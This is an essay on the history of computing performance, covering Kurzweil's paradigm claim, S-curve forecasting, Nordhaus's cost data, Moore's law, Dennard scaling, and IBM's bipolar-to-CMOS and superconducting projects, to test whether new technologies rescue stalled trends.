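# Have new paradigms reliably rescued stalling computing trends?

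## The claim and how to test it

Computing has improved for more than a century through a succession of technologies. Engineers built calculating machines from gears and electrical relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, and since the 1960s integrated circuits, which are silicon chips that each hold many transistors. Each technology improved quickly for a time and then became hard to improve further. Many forecasters conclude that when one technology stalls, another takes over, so the growth of computing does not depend on any one of them. Some now apply this reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI) and expect its present obstacles to delay progress only briefly.

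### Two versions of the claim

The best-known version of the claim comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who uses "paradigm" to mean a method or approach to solving a problem. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that a paradigm "provides exponential growth until the method exhausts its potential", and that a fundamental change of approach then lets the growth continue. (Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, such as doubling every two years.) Each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Overall growth continues because a new S-curve begins as the old one flattens. By Kurzweil's count, this had already happened at least four times in computing.

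He also gave a reason why successors should arrive on time. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, he argued that as a paradigm matures, pressure builds for the next one and research money flows towards it, so the new one is generally at work in some niche before the old one reaches its limit. His example is the vacuum tube, the glass device that switched currents in early computers. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking tubes until they could no longer maintain a vacuum inside them. By then, around 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios. He made his boldest claim in a talk printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), saying that at least twenty paradigms were waiting to take over from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Nobody could tell which would prevail, he said, but "invariably"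 one of them would be suited to continuing the growth.

Kurzweil bases this on a simple model in which V is the power of computers per unit of cost and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power available, so dW/dt = bV. Together these give dV/dt = abV, which is exponential growth at the rate ab. If spending on computation also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises. But the equations include no limits on a technology and no search for a successor. They assume that new methods always arrive in time, and only the historical record can show whether that is true.

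The evidence needed to refute the claim depends on how strong the claim is. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish people who think a technological transformation of society is inevitable from those who think it is only likely. In computing, one stalled technology that was never replaced would refute the claim that new paradigms invariably replace stalled ones, but refuting the claim that they are likely to would require showing that such failures are common. Fisher and Severini also note that bottlenecks may become more numerous and more difficult as technology grows more complex, and that new ideas can outpace them, keep up with them or fall behind. They say Kurzweil's accelerating growth requires ideas to outpace the bottlenecks.

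The current version of the claim in AI is more specific about timing. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considered what would happen if large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, stopped improving with greater scale. He expects "a few months of confusion" while the leading companies try out proposals they already have. He then expects scaling to continue from where it left off, most likely at the old rate.

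Alexander has also described a succession of technologies that ended. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he traces the airspeed record through three or four generations of engine, each replacing the previous one when that engine reached its limit. The final generation, ramjets, topped out at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. Nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better, and the record still stands.

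### Rescue and change of measure

A bakery can illustrate the terms used here. A baker has cut the time it takes to bake a loaf by a tenth every year by improving a brick oven. The fall in baking time is the trend, meaning the change in one measured quantity over time, and the brick oven is the paradigm. Once the oven is as hot as the crust will stand, the yearly gains shrink to almost nothing and the baker is on a plateau. A different kind of oven that takes over the work is the successor. The gap lasts from the start of the plateau until baking time again falls by a tenth a year. The new oven's arrival does not by itself close the gap, because the oven may at first be no faster than the old one, or may improve more slowly. If the old rate does return, the change counts as a rescue.

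Suppose the baker buys a second brick oven instead, and later two more. Loaves per hour keep rising, but a customer who wants one loaf waits as long as before. This is a change of measure, in which the old quantity stays flat while growth continues in a different or broader one. It is as good as a rescue for a customer ordering for a wedding, but doesn't help someone who needs a single loaf quickly.

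Much of the argument about computing depends on the choice of measure. Kurzweil preferred computing speed per unit of cost to the number of transistors on a chip because it reflects ingenuity at every level, including processor design as well as circuits. Speed per dollar matters to buyers, but it can keep growing in more ways than a narrower measure can, so it may rise smoothly while something a particular job depends on stays flat. A fair test requires choosing the measure before looking at what happened next.

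We also need to define how large a change counts as a new paradigm. If every refinement in manufacturing counts, there will always be a successor and the claim is true by definition. A paradigm must be a technically distinct way of doing a job, with its own limit.

### Why the bend is hard to see in advance

The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

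Here L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and m is the midpoint, the moment at which the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Well before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and the formula reduces to

y(t) ≈ L e^(k(t − m)),

which is an ordinary exponential. The logistic curve falls short of this exponential by the fraction y/L, which is also how far it has climbed towards its ceiling. At 1 percent of the ceiling the two differ by 1 percent, and ordinary measurement error would swamp the difference. The growth rate at any moment is k(1 − y/L). A quantity that starts out doubling every two years is therefore still doubling at a pace of once every 2.2 years when it has reached a tenth of its ceiling. At half the ceiling the figure is four years.

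Early data are also almost useless for estimating the ceiling. In the approximate formula, the ceiling L and the midpoint m appear only as the product L e^(−km), so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint produces the same early curve. For a quantity that begins by doubling every two years, a ceiling ten times higher requires a midpoint only about 6.6 years later. The two curves differ by less than 1 percent until the one with the lower ceiling reaches a hundredth of that ceiling.

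John D. Cook tested this by simulation in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*. He generated 16 points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added a little noise and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software found no answer when the points came only from the left tail, where the curve reaches about 12 percent of its ceiling, or when they extended to the midpoint. Taking more points from the same stretch of curve did not fix the failed fits. Points extending to 88 percent of the ceiling gave estimates from 0.83 to 1.70, and extending them to 95 percent narrowed the range to 0.90 to 1.18. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), by Sandberg and colleagues, similarly concludes that, for time series in general, an S-curve often fits the past very well but tends to forecast poorly unless the data run from before the bend to after it.

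The errors also tend to go in one direction. In the simulations in Wagenvoort's *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), standard fitting methods underestimated the ceiling on average, and the bias could persist even with 30 percent of the curve observed. People who fit S-curves to young technologies will therefore tend to date the plateau too early. Alexander's list of such mistakes starts with *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fitted an S-curve to AI capabilities and dated the bend to June 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), however, reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

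None of this supports simply extending the exponential, since the same early data fit both a nearby ceiling and a distant one. The dependable evidence comes from technologies whose growth has already slowed.

### The arithmetic of stacked S-curves

Suppose an idealised paradigm doubles performance every two years for ten years and then stops improving. Those five doublings multiply performance by 32. If a second paradigm takes over immediately and does the same, performance after 20 years is 32 × 32 = 1,024 times its starting level, and the doubling time has stayed at two years throughout. The table compares this history with three less favourable ones.

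| What follows the first ten years | Total growth | Years taken | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equal successor, at once | 1,024 | 20 | 2 years |
| An equal successor, after a five-year gap | 1,024 | 25 | 2.5 years |
| A successor that yields only a factor of 4 in ten years | 128 | 20 | about 2.9 years |
| No successor | 32 | 20 | 4 years |

The five-year gap ends in a rescue because the old rate returns, but performance then stays five years behind the unbroken trend, a factor of about 5.7. To catch up within ten years, the successor would have to double performance every 16 months instead of every 24. The weak successor arrives on time and improves on what came before, but performance then doubles only every five years, and after two decades it is an eighth of what the old trend would have produced. A casual historian would still record it as another successful change of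 paradigm.

Real paradigms overlap, and their effects can multiply, as when better programs run on better chips. Ge and colleagues multiplied together a fixed number of identical S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. They proved that the product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as one component after another flattens, and hardly at all after the last midpoint. This happens because the growth rates of multiplied quantities add up. While five components are growing freely, the total rate is five times that of one, and when the first saturates, it drops to four times. The slowdown depends on the assumption that no new components ever join. If a new S-curve entered each time an old one flattened, the rate would hold steady. Ge and colleagues accept that, in their model, exponential progress lasts as long as breakthroughs keep coming, and that nothing guarantees they will.

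Losses of this size are easy to miss on the charts forecasters use for long trends. These charts are usually logarithmic, so each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by ten, and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. A quantity that doubles every two years for a century grows by a factor of 2^50, or about fifteen steps of ten. On a chart of that growth 15 centimetres high and 10 centimetres wide, a five-year halt appears as a flat stretch 5 millimetres long and lowers the rest of the line by about 7.5 millimetres. The eightfold loss from the weak successor lowers it by about 9 millimetres. If machines built in the same year differ tenfold in performance for their price, their points spread over 10 millimetres and can hide either loss. The chart may also have few points. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines for the whole twentieth century, an average of two or three every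 five years.

Repeated halts can be hard to see on a chart that covers a century. If performance normally doubles every two years, four five-year halts would leave 40 doublings instead of 50, and the final figure would be about a thousand times smaller. The line would still rise by twelve orders of magnitude instead of fifteen, and a reader who had never seen the unbroken version would take it for steady progress. But someone planning ten years ahead would notice even one such halt, because it would cut an expected 32-fold gain to less than sixfold.

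A chart of the whole century is therefore too coarse to settle the question, and each stall needs to be examined in detail. Did a successor arrive, meaning a distinct method that took over the same job? How long was the gap, counted from the start of the plateau regardless of when the successor was invented? Did the same quantity return to its old growth rate, or did the growth move to another measure?

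## From mechanical calculators to the first chips, 1890 to 1965

Between 1890 and 1965, engineers replaced the working parts of calculating machines four times, moving from geared wheels to the first chips. All these parts do arithmetic by changing from one state to another, but they differ in how fast they change, how often they fail and how much it costs to connect thousands of them.

### How each machine calculated

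Herman Hollerith, an American engineer, built his electrical tabulator to count people. A clerk laid a punched card under a set of pins. Each pin that passed through a hole closed a circuit, and an electromagnet moved a dial forward by one. The economist William Nordhaus reports in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) that the machine processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours in an 1889 government test, about one every two seconds. It could not subtract, multiply or divide, but the 1890 United States census needed only counts.

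Desk calculators had a toothed wheel for each decimal digit. When a wheel completed a turn, it carried the one by moving the next wheel forward one place. In electromechanical models, a motor drove the wheels. Speed was limited because the metal wheels took time to start and stop, and someone had to key in every number. Still, *Computer performance by orders of magnitude* lists a 1940s model that took about ten seconds to multiply two ten-digit numbers, compared with more than eight minutes with pen and paper. For addition, a skilled abacus user could be faster than the machine. Nordhaus describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo between the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan and an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry. On columns of 50 numbers, the abacus champion averaged 75 seconds and the calculator operator averaged 120.

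A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens or closes. Engineers can wire relays so that current flows only when certain switches are closed and others open, and a large enough network can add binary numbers and store the result. Konrad Zuse's Z3, completed in Berlin in 1941, was the first programmable digital computer. It did 1.2 additions a second and took about three seconds to multiply two numbers. Relays were still mechanical, and at every step a strip of metal needed several thousandths of a second to move and settle.

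In a vacuum tube only electrons move. A heated filament releases them, a metal plate attracts them across the vacuum, and the voltage on a wire grid in between starts or stops the current in about a millionth of a second. ENIAC, which the US Army unveiled in 1946, did about 5,000 additions a second, some 4,000 times as many as the Z3. It needed roughly 18,000 tubes, and their filaments burned out like those of light bulbs. According to a comment on the blog post *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023), tube computers such as ENIAC were calculating for only 50 to 60 percent of the day. Even if it ran only half the time, ENIAC would have averaged about 2,000 times the Z3's speed.

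A transistor controls current inside a solid semiconductor. It has no filament to heat or burn out, so it can be smaller, cooler and more reliable than a tube. Bell Laboratories invented it in 1947, and it entered computers between 1953 and 1956. Wiring then became the main difficulty. Workers had to connect the transistors by hand, so a more powerful machine had more joints to solder and more that could fail. Engineers built the first integrated circuits in 1958 and 1959, which removed much of this work by putting several components on one piece of semiconductor.

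### Kurzweil's chart of five paradigms

Kurzweil presents electromechanical machines, relays, tubes, transistors and chips as a single sequence of five technologies. His chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars and on a logarithmic scale. It includes a tabulator from the 1890 census, a relay-based code-breaking machine from World War II and a vacuum-tube computer that predicted Eisenhower's election, followed by computers built from transistors and then chips. Each point marks the best price-performance of its day, according to *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), an investor's blog post that updates the chart.

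In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, and every two years between 1950 and 1966. If so, growth was already fast before electronics, and each new technology only sped it up.

Kurzweil took his figures from magazine articles, published chronologies, the websites of computer museums and data that the roboticist Hans Moravec had compiled. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, drew a similar chart from 150 machines. He estimated that by 1940 mechanical and electromechanical calculators had made calculation a thousand times faster than it was by hand. Because Kurzweil used some of Moravec's data, the resemblance between the charts is only weak evidence that either is right.

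Some forecasters extend the whole chart as a single trend. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted one curve to the period since 1900 and projected roughly a thousandfold improvement in price-performance by 2030, compared with tenfold from extending the recent exponential trend. But the essay *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that by Kurzweil's own data, price-performance in 2023 was about a hundred times lower than he had projected. Fitting one curve to the whole century makes sense only if the decades before electronics belong to the same trend as the decades since.

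### Nordhaus's measurements

Nordhaus gathered price and performance figures for 253 devices. To compare an adding machine with a personal computer, he set the speed of a person working by hand at 1. Such a person takes about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. For the oldest machines he relied on addition time, and where a machine could not multiply he assumed that its operator would add repeatedly. For others he drew on formulas that combine several properties, including one from Moravec:

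power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)

The numerator estimates how much information one operation handles. The denominator is the average time per operation in a job with seven additions for every multiplication. Halving the addition and multiplication times doubles a machine's power, while doubling its memory adds only 1 to the numerator.

For machines from the mid-1940s to the early 1970s, Nordhaus used an index by Kenneth Knight, an early researcher on computer performance. *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) describes Knight's data, which cover 225 computers available between 1944 and 1963 and 63 more from then until 1967. The data include each machine's speed and how many seconds of computing time a dollar would rent. For recent machines, Nordhaus used standard test programs.

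Joining several measures end to end can introduce errors that accumulate over a century. As a check, Nordhaus had a colleague time a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a modern personal computer. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times as powerful by the joined index, which is very close for a comparison on this scale.

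To calculate costs, Nordhaus assumed 10 percent real interest, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added operating expenses. The table gives his average annual rates of change between the median machines of successive periods. The rates are logarithmic, so a quantity growing at r percent a year doubles in about 69/r years, or about a year and a half at 47 percent.

| From | To | Growth in computing power (percent a year) | Fall in cost per unit of power (percent a year) |
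|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation by hand | Late 19th century | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Late 19th century | 1900–1939 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 1900–1939 | 1940s | 19.0 | 5.3 |
| 1940s | 1950s | 47.2 | 38.9 |
| 1950s | 1960s | 44.0 | 42.7 |
| 1960s | 1970s | 24.9 | 31.1 |

Nordhaus also fitted a line to the cost figures, allowing its slope to change in 1945 and every ten years after that. Before 1945 the cost of computing fell by 0.6 percent a year, a rate he could not distinguish from zero. From 1945 to 1955 it fell by 45 percent a year. When he estimated the year of the break from the data, 1944 fitted best, though neighbouring years fitted almost as well. In an earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), he had put the entire gain in the century before the war at perhaps a factor of ten.

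Kurzweil's estimate that price-performance doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 would have meant an increase by a factor of about 10,000. Nordhaus's fitted line gives a factor of about 12 over the same period, with nearly all of the increase after 1945.

The pre-war data are poor. Nordhaus found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 reasonably reliable, and estimates for early machines varied by as much as a factor of three. The median machine of 1900–1939 was 2.7 times as powerful as its late nineteenth-century counterpart, so measurement error could account for all of that gain, or the true gain could be much larger. But measurement error can hardly explain a disagreement of several hundredfold. The choice of machines explains some of the disagreement, since Kurzweil plotted only the best of their day. Yet Nordhaus put even the best pre-war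 machines at 10 to 100 times manual speed, far below Moravec's figure of a thousand times.

How much computing improved in the 1940s also depends on the measure. The median machine of that decade was 94 times as powerful as the pre-war median, but the cost of a given amount of calculation fell only to a little over a quarter of its former level. The first electronic computers were extremely fast but also extremely expensive. They suited an army that needed artillery tables quickly, but offices that wanted cheap addition benefited little until the 1950s.

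### Tuomi's objections

In his 2002 paper *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Ilkka Tuomi objected to the idea that one law governs the whole history of computing. He argued that Moore's law began as a point about the cheapest way to manufacture chips, and that later writers stretched it to cover processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. He also found that the common versions of the law had not held in the preceding decades. Kling, in *The Pessimist*, quotes him describing Moore's law as an example of how myths spread into scientific articles, industrialists' speeches and government reports. Tuomi concluded that people extending the law had removed "some of the kinks in historical evolution" and created facts when they needed them.

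Kurzweil's forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Over 20 years, doubling every 18 months multiplies a quantity by about 10,000, while doubling every three years multiplies it by about 100.

Kurzweil defends the longer trend in computing by arguing that Moore's law is only its fifth paradigm. If calculations per dollar were growing long before anyone made a chip, a dispute over how quickly transistor counts doubled cannot disprove that trend.

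Nordhaus's data support this defence for the period after 1945. The cost of a computation fell by 37 percent a year between 1945 and 1980, a decline that was well under way before Moore's 1965 observation. The data don't support a continuous trend back to 1890, so Tuomi was right about the kinks. A single curve drawn through the century hides the largest one, the break in the 1940s. Growth after the war was also uneven. AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed an earlier version of Nordhaus's data, noted that growth was below 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s but around 80 percent after 1980.

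### Had the old technologies stalled?

Mechanical calculation is the only one of these technologies whose progress had clearly slowed before its successor arrived. By the 1920s and 1930s the machines had perhaps ten times the capability of a skilled clerk, and the cost of using them was barely falling. But the cost of computing had fallen by only 3.8 percent a year in the move from hand calculation to the first machines, and after 1945 it fell more than ten times as fast, so electronics started a new trend more than it rescued an old one. If this counts as a rescue, it came after a gap of about four decades, from around 1900 to the mid-1940s.

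The replacement for gears was available for much of that time. In 1918 the British physicists William Eccles and Frank Jordan devised a vacuum-tube circuit that could hold either of two states, and so store a binary digit. Radio makers bought tubes in large numbers in the 1920s, while calculator makers went on using gears. This fits Kurzweil's observation that a new paradigm usually starts in a niche, but slow progress in calculators did not bring tubes into computing. That took a customer with an urgent need, which in wartime was usually a government. Kurzweil recounts in *Turing's Prophecy* that the German Aircraft Research Institute stopped funding Zuse's work because its chief engineer saw nothing in German aircraft that calculation could improve. The US Army, by contrast, paid for ENIAC because it wanted artillery tables.

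Relay computers had little time to stall before tube machines appeared. The relay machines in Nordhaus's study date from 1939 to 1944, and the tube machines begin in 1942. Relay computers were still improving in 1946, when Bell Laboratories' Model V did 1.2 multiplications a second, about four times as many as the Z3. Tubes displaced relays because they were thousands of times faster.

The change from tubes to transistors is a better test, because growth was fast on both sides of it. Engineers may well have reached the limit of how small they could make a tube, as Kurzweil says, but the cost of computing shows no clear plateau. It fell by 45 percent a year in the decade to 1955 and by 42.5 percent a year in the decade after. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, likewise says computing power doubled every two years through the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s. But these estimates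 are imprecise. The margin of error on Nordhaus's estimate of the change in slope in 1955 is about 21 percentage points either way, so there could have been a substantial slowdown, though probably not a halt. Transistor machines enter his study in 1956 and tube machines drop out in 1961, so buyers could choose either for about five years. Transistors were a better technology, but they arrived before tubes had visibly held computing back, so their success is weak evidence of how long a fast trend takes to recover once it has stalled.

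The first chips also arrived early, by 1959, only a few years after transistors entered computers. Separate transistors remain in Nordhaus's study until 1979. Some of his figures show slower growth in the 1960s and 1970s, after both technologies were available, but he could not establish exactly when the slowdown began or what caused it.

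## Silicon scaling and its rivals, 1965 to 2004

From 1965 to 2004, engineers improved computers mainly by shrinking the transistors on silicon chips. They changed the main type of transistor once, and the change set IBM's largest machines back by several years. Attempts to replace silicon failed, including one that cost IBM about $300 million.

### Moore's forecast and his revision

Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, considered in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) how many components a chip should have to make each one as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the whole circuit. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and that number had been doubling roughly every year. Moore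 expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years and reach 65,000 components by 1975. The roboticist Brooks points out in *The End of Moore’s Law* that Moore's graph rested on only four real data points, from 8 components in 1962 to 64 in 1965.

The forecast came true, and Moore, by then at Intel, explained why in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). He estimated that the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chip area had grown 20-fold, and finer lines had allowed 32 times as many components in the same area, which together gave a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on wiring and on insulation between components.

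But Moore thought better designs could add at most another factor of four, because the newest memory chips already packed their components about as tightly as possible. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980. When S-curves are multiplied, their growth rates add, so the contribution of better designs can be subtracted from the total. A 65,000-fold increase is 16 doublings, and 6.7 of them came from better designs. Without those, there would have been 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years.

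Growth in transistor counts slowed in its second decade, and no new paradigm restored yearly doubling. Critchlow (1999), in *MOSFET Scaling*, estimates that the number of transistors on leading microprocessors rose about 1,600-fold in 25 years, or one doubling every 2.3 years. Yearly doubling would have produced a 33-million-fold increase. Few people remember the slowdown as a failure because "Moore's law" now usually refers to the slower rate.

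### Dennard's rules

Smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out by how much in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. A MOSFET is a transistor whose gate sits on a thin layer of insulator above the silicon. A voltage on the gate lets current flow through the silicon beneath it. The IBM engineers proposed reducing the transistor's voltage and all its dimensions by the same factor. The electric field inside then stays the same, so the smaller transistor behaves like the larger one.

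The table shows what happens when all dimensions shrink by a factor of 1.4. Each entry is the new value divided by the old one.

| Quantity | Proportional to | Voltage also cut by 1.4 | Voltage unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | length × width | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Capacitance (charge held per volt) | area ÷ insulator thickness | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Current | voltage² ÷ insulator thickness | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Switching time | capacitance × voltage ÷ current | 0.7 | 0.5 |
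| Power per transistor | voltage × current | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Power per unit of area | power ÷ area | 1 | 2.8 |

When transistors shrink so that twice as many fit in the same area, and their voltage falls too, each switches 1.4 times as fast on half the power. The chip therefore gives off no more heat than before. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) explains that without this property, adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip.

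Dennard's group tested the rules with a much larger step, shrinking a transistor from 5 micrometres to 1. The small transistor's measured behaviour closely matched the large one's once the group scaled voltage and current by five. Critchlow recounts that when Dennard presented the early results in 1972, the audience laughed at the insulator, which was only 20 nanometres thick. Many engineers believed that 100 nanometres was near the practical limit. By 1998, chips in early production had insulators of about 4 nanometres.

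The 1974 paper also noted that the change in voltage needed to shut a transistor off properly does not shrink with the transistor. Because a transistor leaks a little current even when switched off, this limited how far the operating voltage could be lowered. The industry approached that limit around 2004.

### Repairs that kept silicon going

According to Critchlow, who had been Dennard's manager at IBM, manufacturers repeatedly shrank their transistors from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s but did not lower the voltage as Dennard had prescribed. They kept the supply at 5 volts because customers had invested heavily in 5-volt equipment. By the idealised arithmetic in the table, each shrink at constant voltage nearly triples the heat per unit of area.

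A new circuit design let chipmakers keep using 5 volts for several more years. Early MOSFET circuits used one transistor as a resistor, which drew current even when nothing was changing. Complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) circuits pair two transistors of opposite types so that one is off whenever the other is on, and almost no current flows except during switching. From about 1990, heat and worries about reliability forced chipmakers to lower voltages, and by 1998 some chips ran on 1.8 volts.

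Wires needed a different solution. When a wire shrinks by a factor of 1.4 in every direction, its length falls by that factor but its cross-sectional area halves, so its resistance rises by a factor of 1.4. Signals then take as long as before to cross the wire, while the transistors at either end have become faster. Dennard and colleagues had warned of this in 1974. Engineers responded by keeping wires thicker than the scaling rules prescribed and stacking more layers of them. In the late 1990s they began to replace aluminium with copper, which conducts better.

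Manufacturers also had to print finer patterns, which they did by optical lithography, projecting light through a mask onto the silicon. In 1975 Moore expected electron beams and X-rays to provide the necessary resolution. But manufacturers did not need either for volume production in this period. They kept using light and shortened its wavelength, from 436 nanometres with mercury lamps to 193 nanometres with ultraviolet lasers by the early 2000s.

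Critchlow estimates that clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose about 3,000-fold in 25 years. Faster transistors contributed a factor of about 100, and better circuits and processor designs contributed a further factor of 30.

Most of this was refinement within one paradigm. It shows that silicon had an unusually long S-curve, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a successor arrives once a paradigm reaches its limits. Mainframes provide better evidence, because their old type of transistor did reach its limits.

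### IBM's move from bipolar to CMOS

Mainframes are the large computers that banks and airlines use to process transactions. Until the early 1990s, IBM built its mainframes from bipolar transistors, in which a small current controls a larger one. These were the fastest transistors available, but their circuits drew a substantial current even when idle (Etiemble 2022, *Technologies and Computing Paradigms*). The transistors were also harder to pack onto a chip.

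Heat was the main limit. According to Electronics Cooling's *Evolution of Air and Water Cooling for Electronic Systems*, heat per unit area in IBM's modules rose steeply in the 1980s, until water cooling became the most effective way to control it. By the end a single module gave off about 2,700 watts. In *The History of the Mainframe*, the retired IBM employees Guadagno, Nasser and Price recall that bipolar performance was by then doubling only about every four years, while CMOS performance doubled every 18 months. IBM could not afford a factory for another bipolar generation.

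IBM announced its last bipolar mainframe in 1993 and its first CMOS replacement a year later. Guadagno and colleagues give the power of IBM's largest single system in each year, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS):

| Year | Transistor type | MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Bipolar | 124 |
| 1991 | Bipolar | 248 |
| 1993 | Bipolar | 405 |
| 1994 | CMOS | 66 |
| 1995 | CMOS | 186 |
| 1996 | CMOS | 413 |
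| 1997 | CMOS | 505 |
| 1998 | CMOS | 1,148 |
| 1999 | CMOS | 1,719 |

The first CMOS system had about a sixth of the processing power of the machine it followed. By these figures, IBM needed three years to match the earlier machine with CMOS. The IBM engineers Slegel and Averill (1999) date the recovery to 1997, a year later than these figures suggest, when the fourth CMOS generation equalled the last bipolar system. In the meantime, IBM kept selling bipolar machines to customers who needed the speed and offered ways to link several CMOS machines together.

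The length of the gap depends on how recovery is measured. Growth resumed almost at once, as CMOS systems doubled in power about once a year between 1994 and 1998. Returning to the old trend took longer. If bipolar machines had continued from 1993 at the slow pace of one doubling every four years, they would have reached about 960 MIPS by 1998, the year CMOS passed that level. But between 1982 and 1993 the power of IBM's largest system had doubled every 2.7 years. CMOS came within 10% of an extension of that trend in 1999 and did not pass it until 2003, ten years after the last bipolar announcement.

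The start of the plateau is harder to date. The retired employees remember a slowdown before 1993, but the system totals don't show one. IBM was combining up to ten processors in a machine, which may have kept the totals rising while individual processors improved more slowly. If so, measuring whole machines instead of single processors had already hidden part of the stall.

According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shift of mainframe CPUs to CMOS*, Hitachi kept an improved bipolar design, mixed with some CMOS, for its 1995 mainframes. They were three to four times as fast as rivals built on single-chip CMOS processors, which helped Hitachi's business grow for three or four years. The museum dates IBM's recovery to 1999, later than IBM's own engineers do, perhaps because it was comparing IBM's machines with Hitachi's faster ones. After 2000, Hitachi bought its mainframe chips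 from IBM.

Later accounts can omit the setback entirely. IBM's own history of the product line describes the 1994 servers as increasing performance more than threefold, then moves on to the successes of 1997 and 1998. The figure may refer to groups of linked machines, but the history doesn't mention that the largest single system had become much less powerful.

Buyers who cared mainly about price saw no setback. *Teardown of a logic chip from a vintage IBM ES/9000 mainframe* (2021) describes a bipolar system that cost $1.5 million and had about twice the performance of a $10,000 personal computer. The comparison is rough, because the mainframe had fast memory and could handle far more data at once. Still, personal computers were quickly gaining computing power per dollar while the performance of IBM's largest systems was falling.

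IBM had unusual advantages in making this change. CMOS was already a large business in other products, and by 1979 IBM's researchers had published a series of papers on fast MOSFET technology, partly aimed at replacing bipolar transistors in mainframes. Although CMOS was mature and improving quickly, IBM still spent three or four years below its previous peak.

According to Guadagno and colleagues, the late-1990s replacements for the last bipolar system used 30 processor chips instead of 5,960, and a power supply of 5 kilovolt-amperes instead of 144. But the switch to CMOS postponed the heat limit by only roughly a decade. Electronics Cooling's *Liquid cooling is back* (2005) reported that CMOS modules were by then giving off as much heat per unit of area as the water-cooled bipolar modules of the early 1990s.

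### IBM's superconducting computer

From 1964 to 1983, IBM also tried to build a more radical successor, a computer made from Josephson junctions (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019, *Cold numbers*). Each junction consists of two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. The superconductors are metals that lose all electrical resistance when cooled close to absolute zero (−273 °C). A junction can switch extremely fast while giving off very little heat.

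The case for the project depended on a forecast about heat. In 1980 Wilhelm Anacker, its leader, estimated that a mainframe running at 250 MIPS would give off about 20 kilowatts if built with the best semiconductors of the day. He thought it impossible to remove that much heat from tightly packed circuits. A superconducting machine would give off less than 10 watts. IBM expected it to be at least ten times, and possibly a hundred times, as fast as a semiconductor machine.

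Physicists were already warning in the 1970s that semiconductors would soon reach a plateau. De Liso and colleagues use the term "presumptive anomaly" for this situation, in which engineers look for a replacement for a working technology because they expect it to fail. Their standard example is the jet engine, which designers pursued while propeller aircraft were still improving rapidly. IBM started work on a replacement early, as Kurzweil's account would predict, but that replacement never took over.

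Liquid helium was expensive, and the junctions had to survive repeated cooling and warming across about 300 degrees without their layers pulling apart. The team also had to switch from lead to niobium. In 1981 IBM appointed a new project leader, Joseph Logue, and only three of the 15 engineers and scientists in his technical unit recommended continuing. The company allowed the project two more years, then cancelled it in September 1983.

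Logue later wrote that the Josephson project's 125 people could not compete with the thousands around the world who were improving silicon. Sales of silicon chips paid for research that led to better chips and more sales, while the project depended on IBM's budget and some government support.

Anacker was right that heat would become a serious problem for bipolar mainframes. But water cooling let them exceed 250 MIPS by 1993, and CMOS mainframes then exceeded 1,000 MIPS on a small fraction of the power. CMOS was also made from silicon but used a different type of transistor, which Dennard's group had been developing at IBM while the Josephson project was under way.

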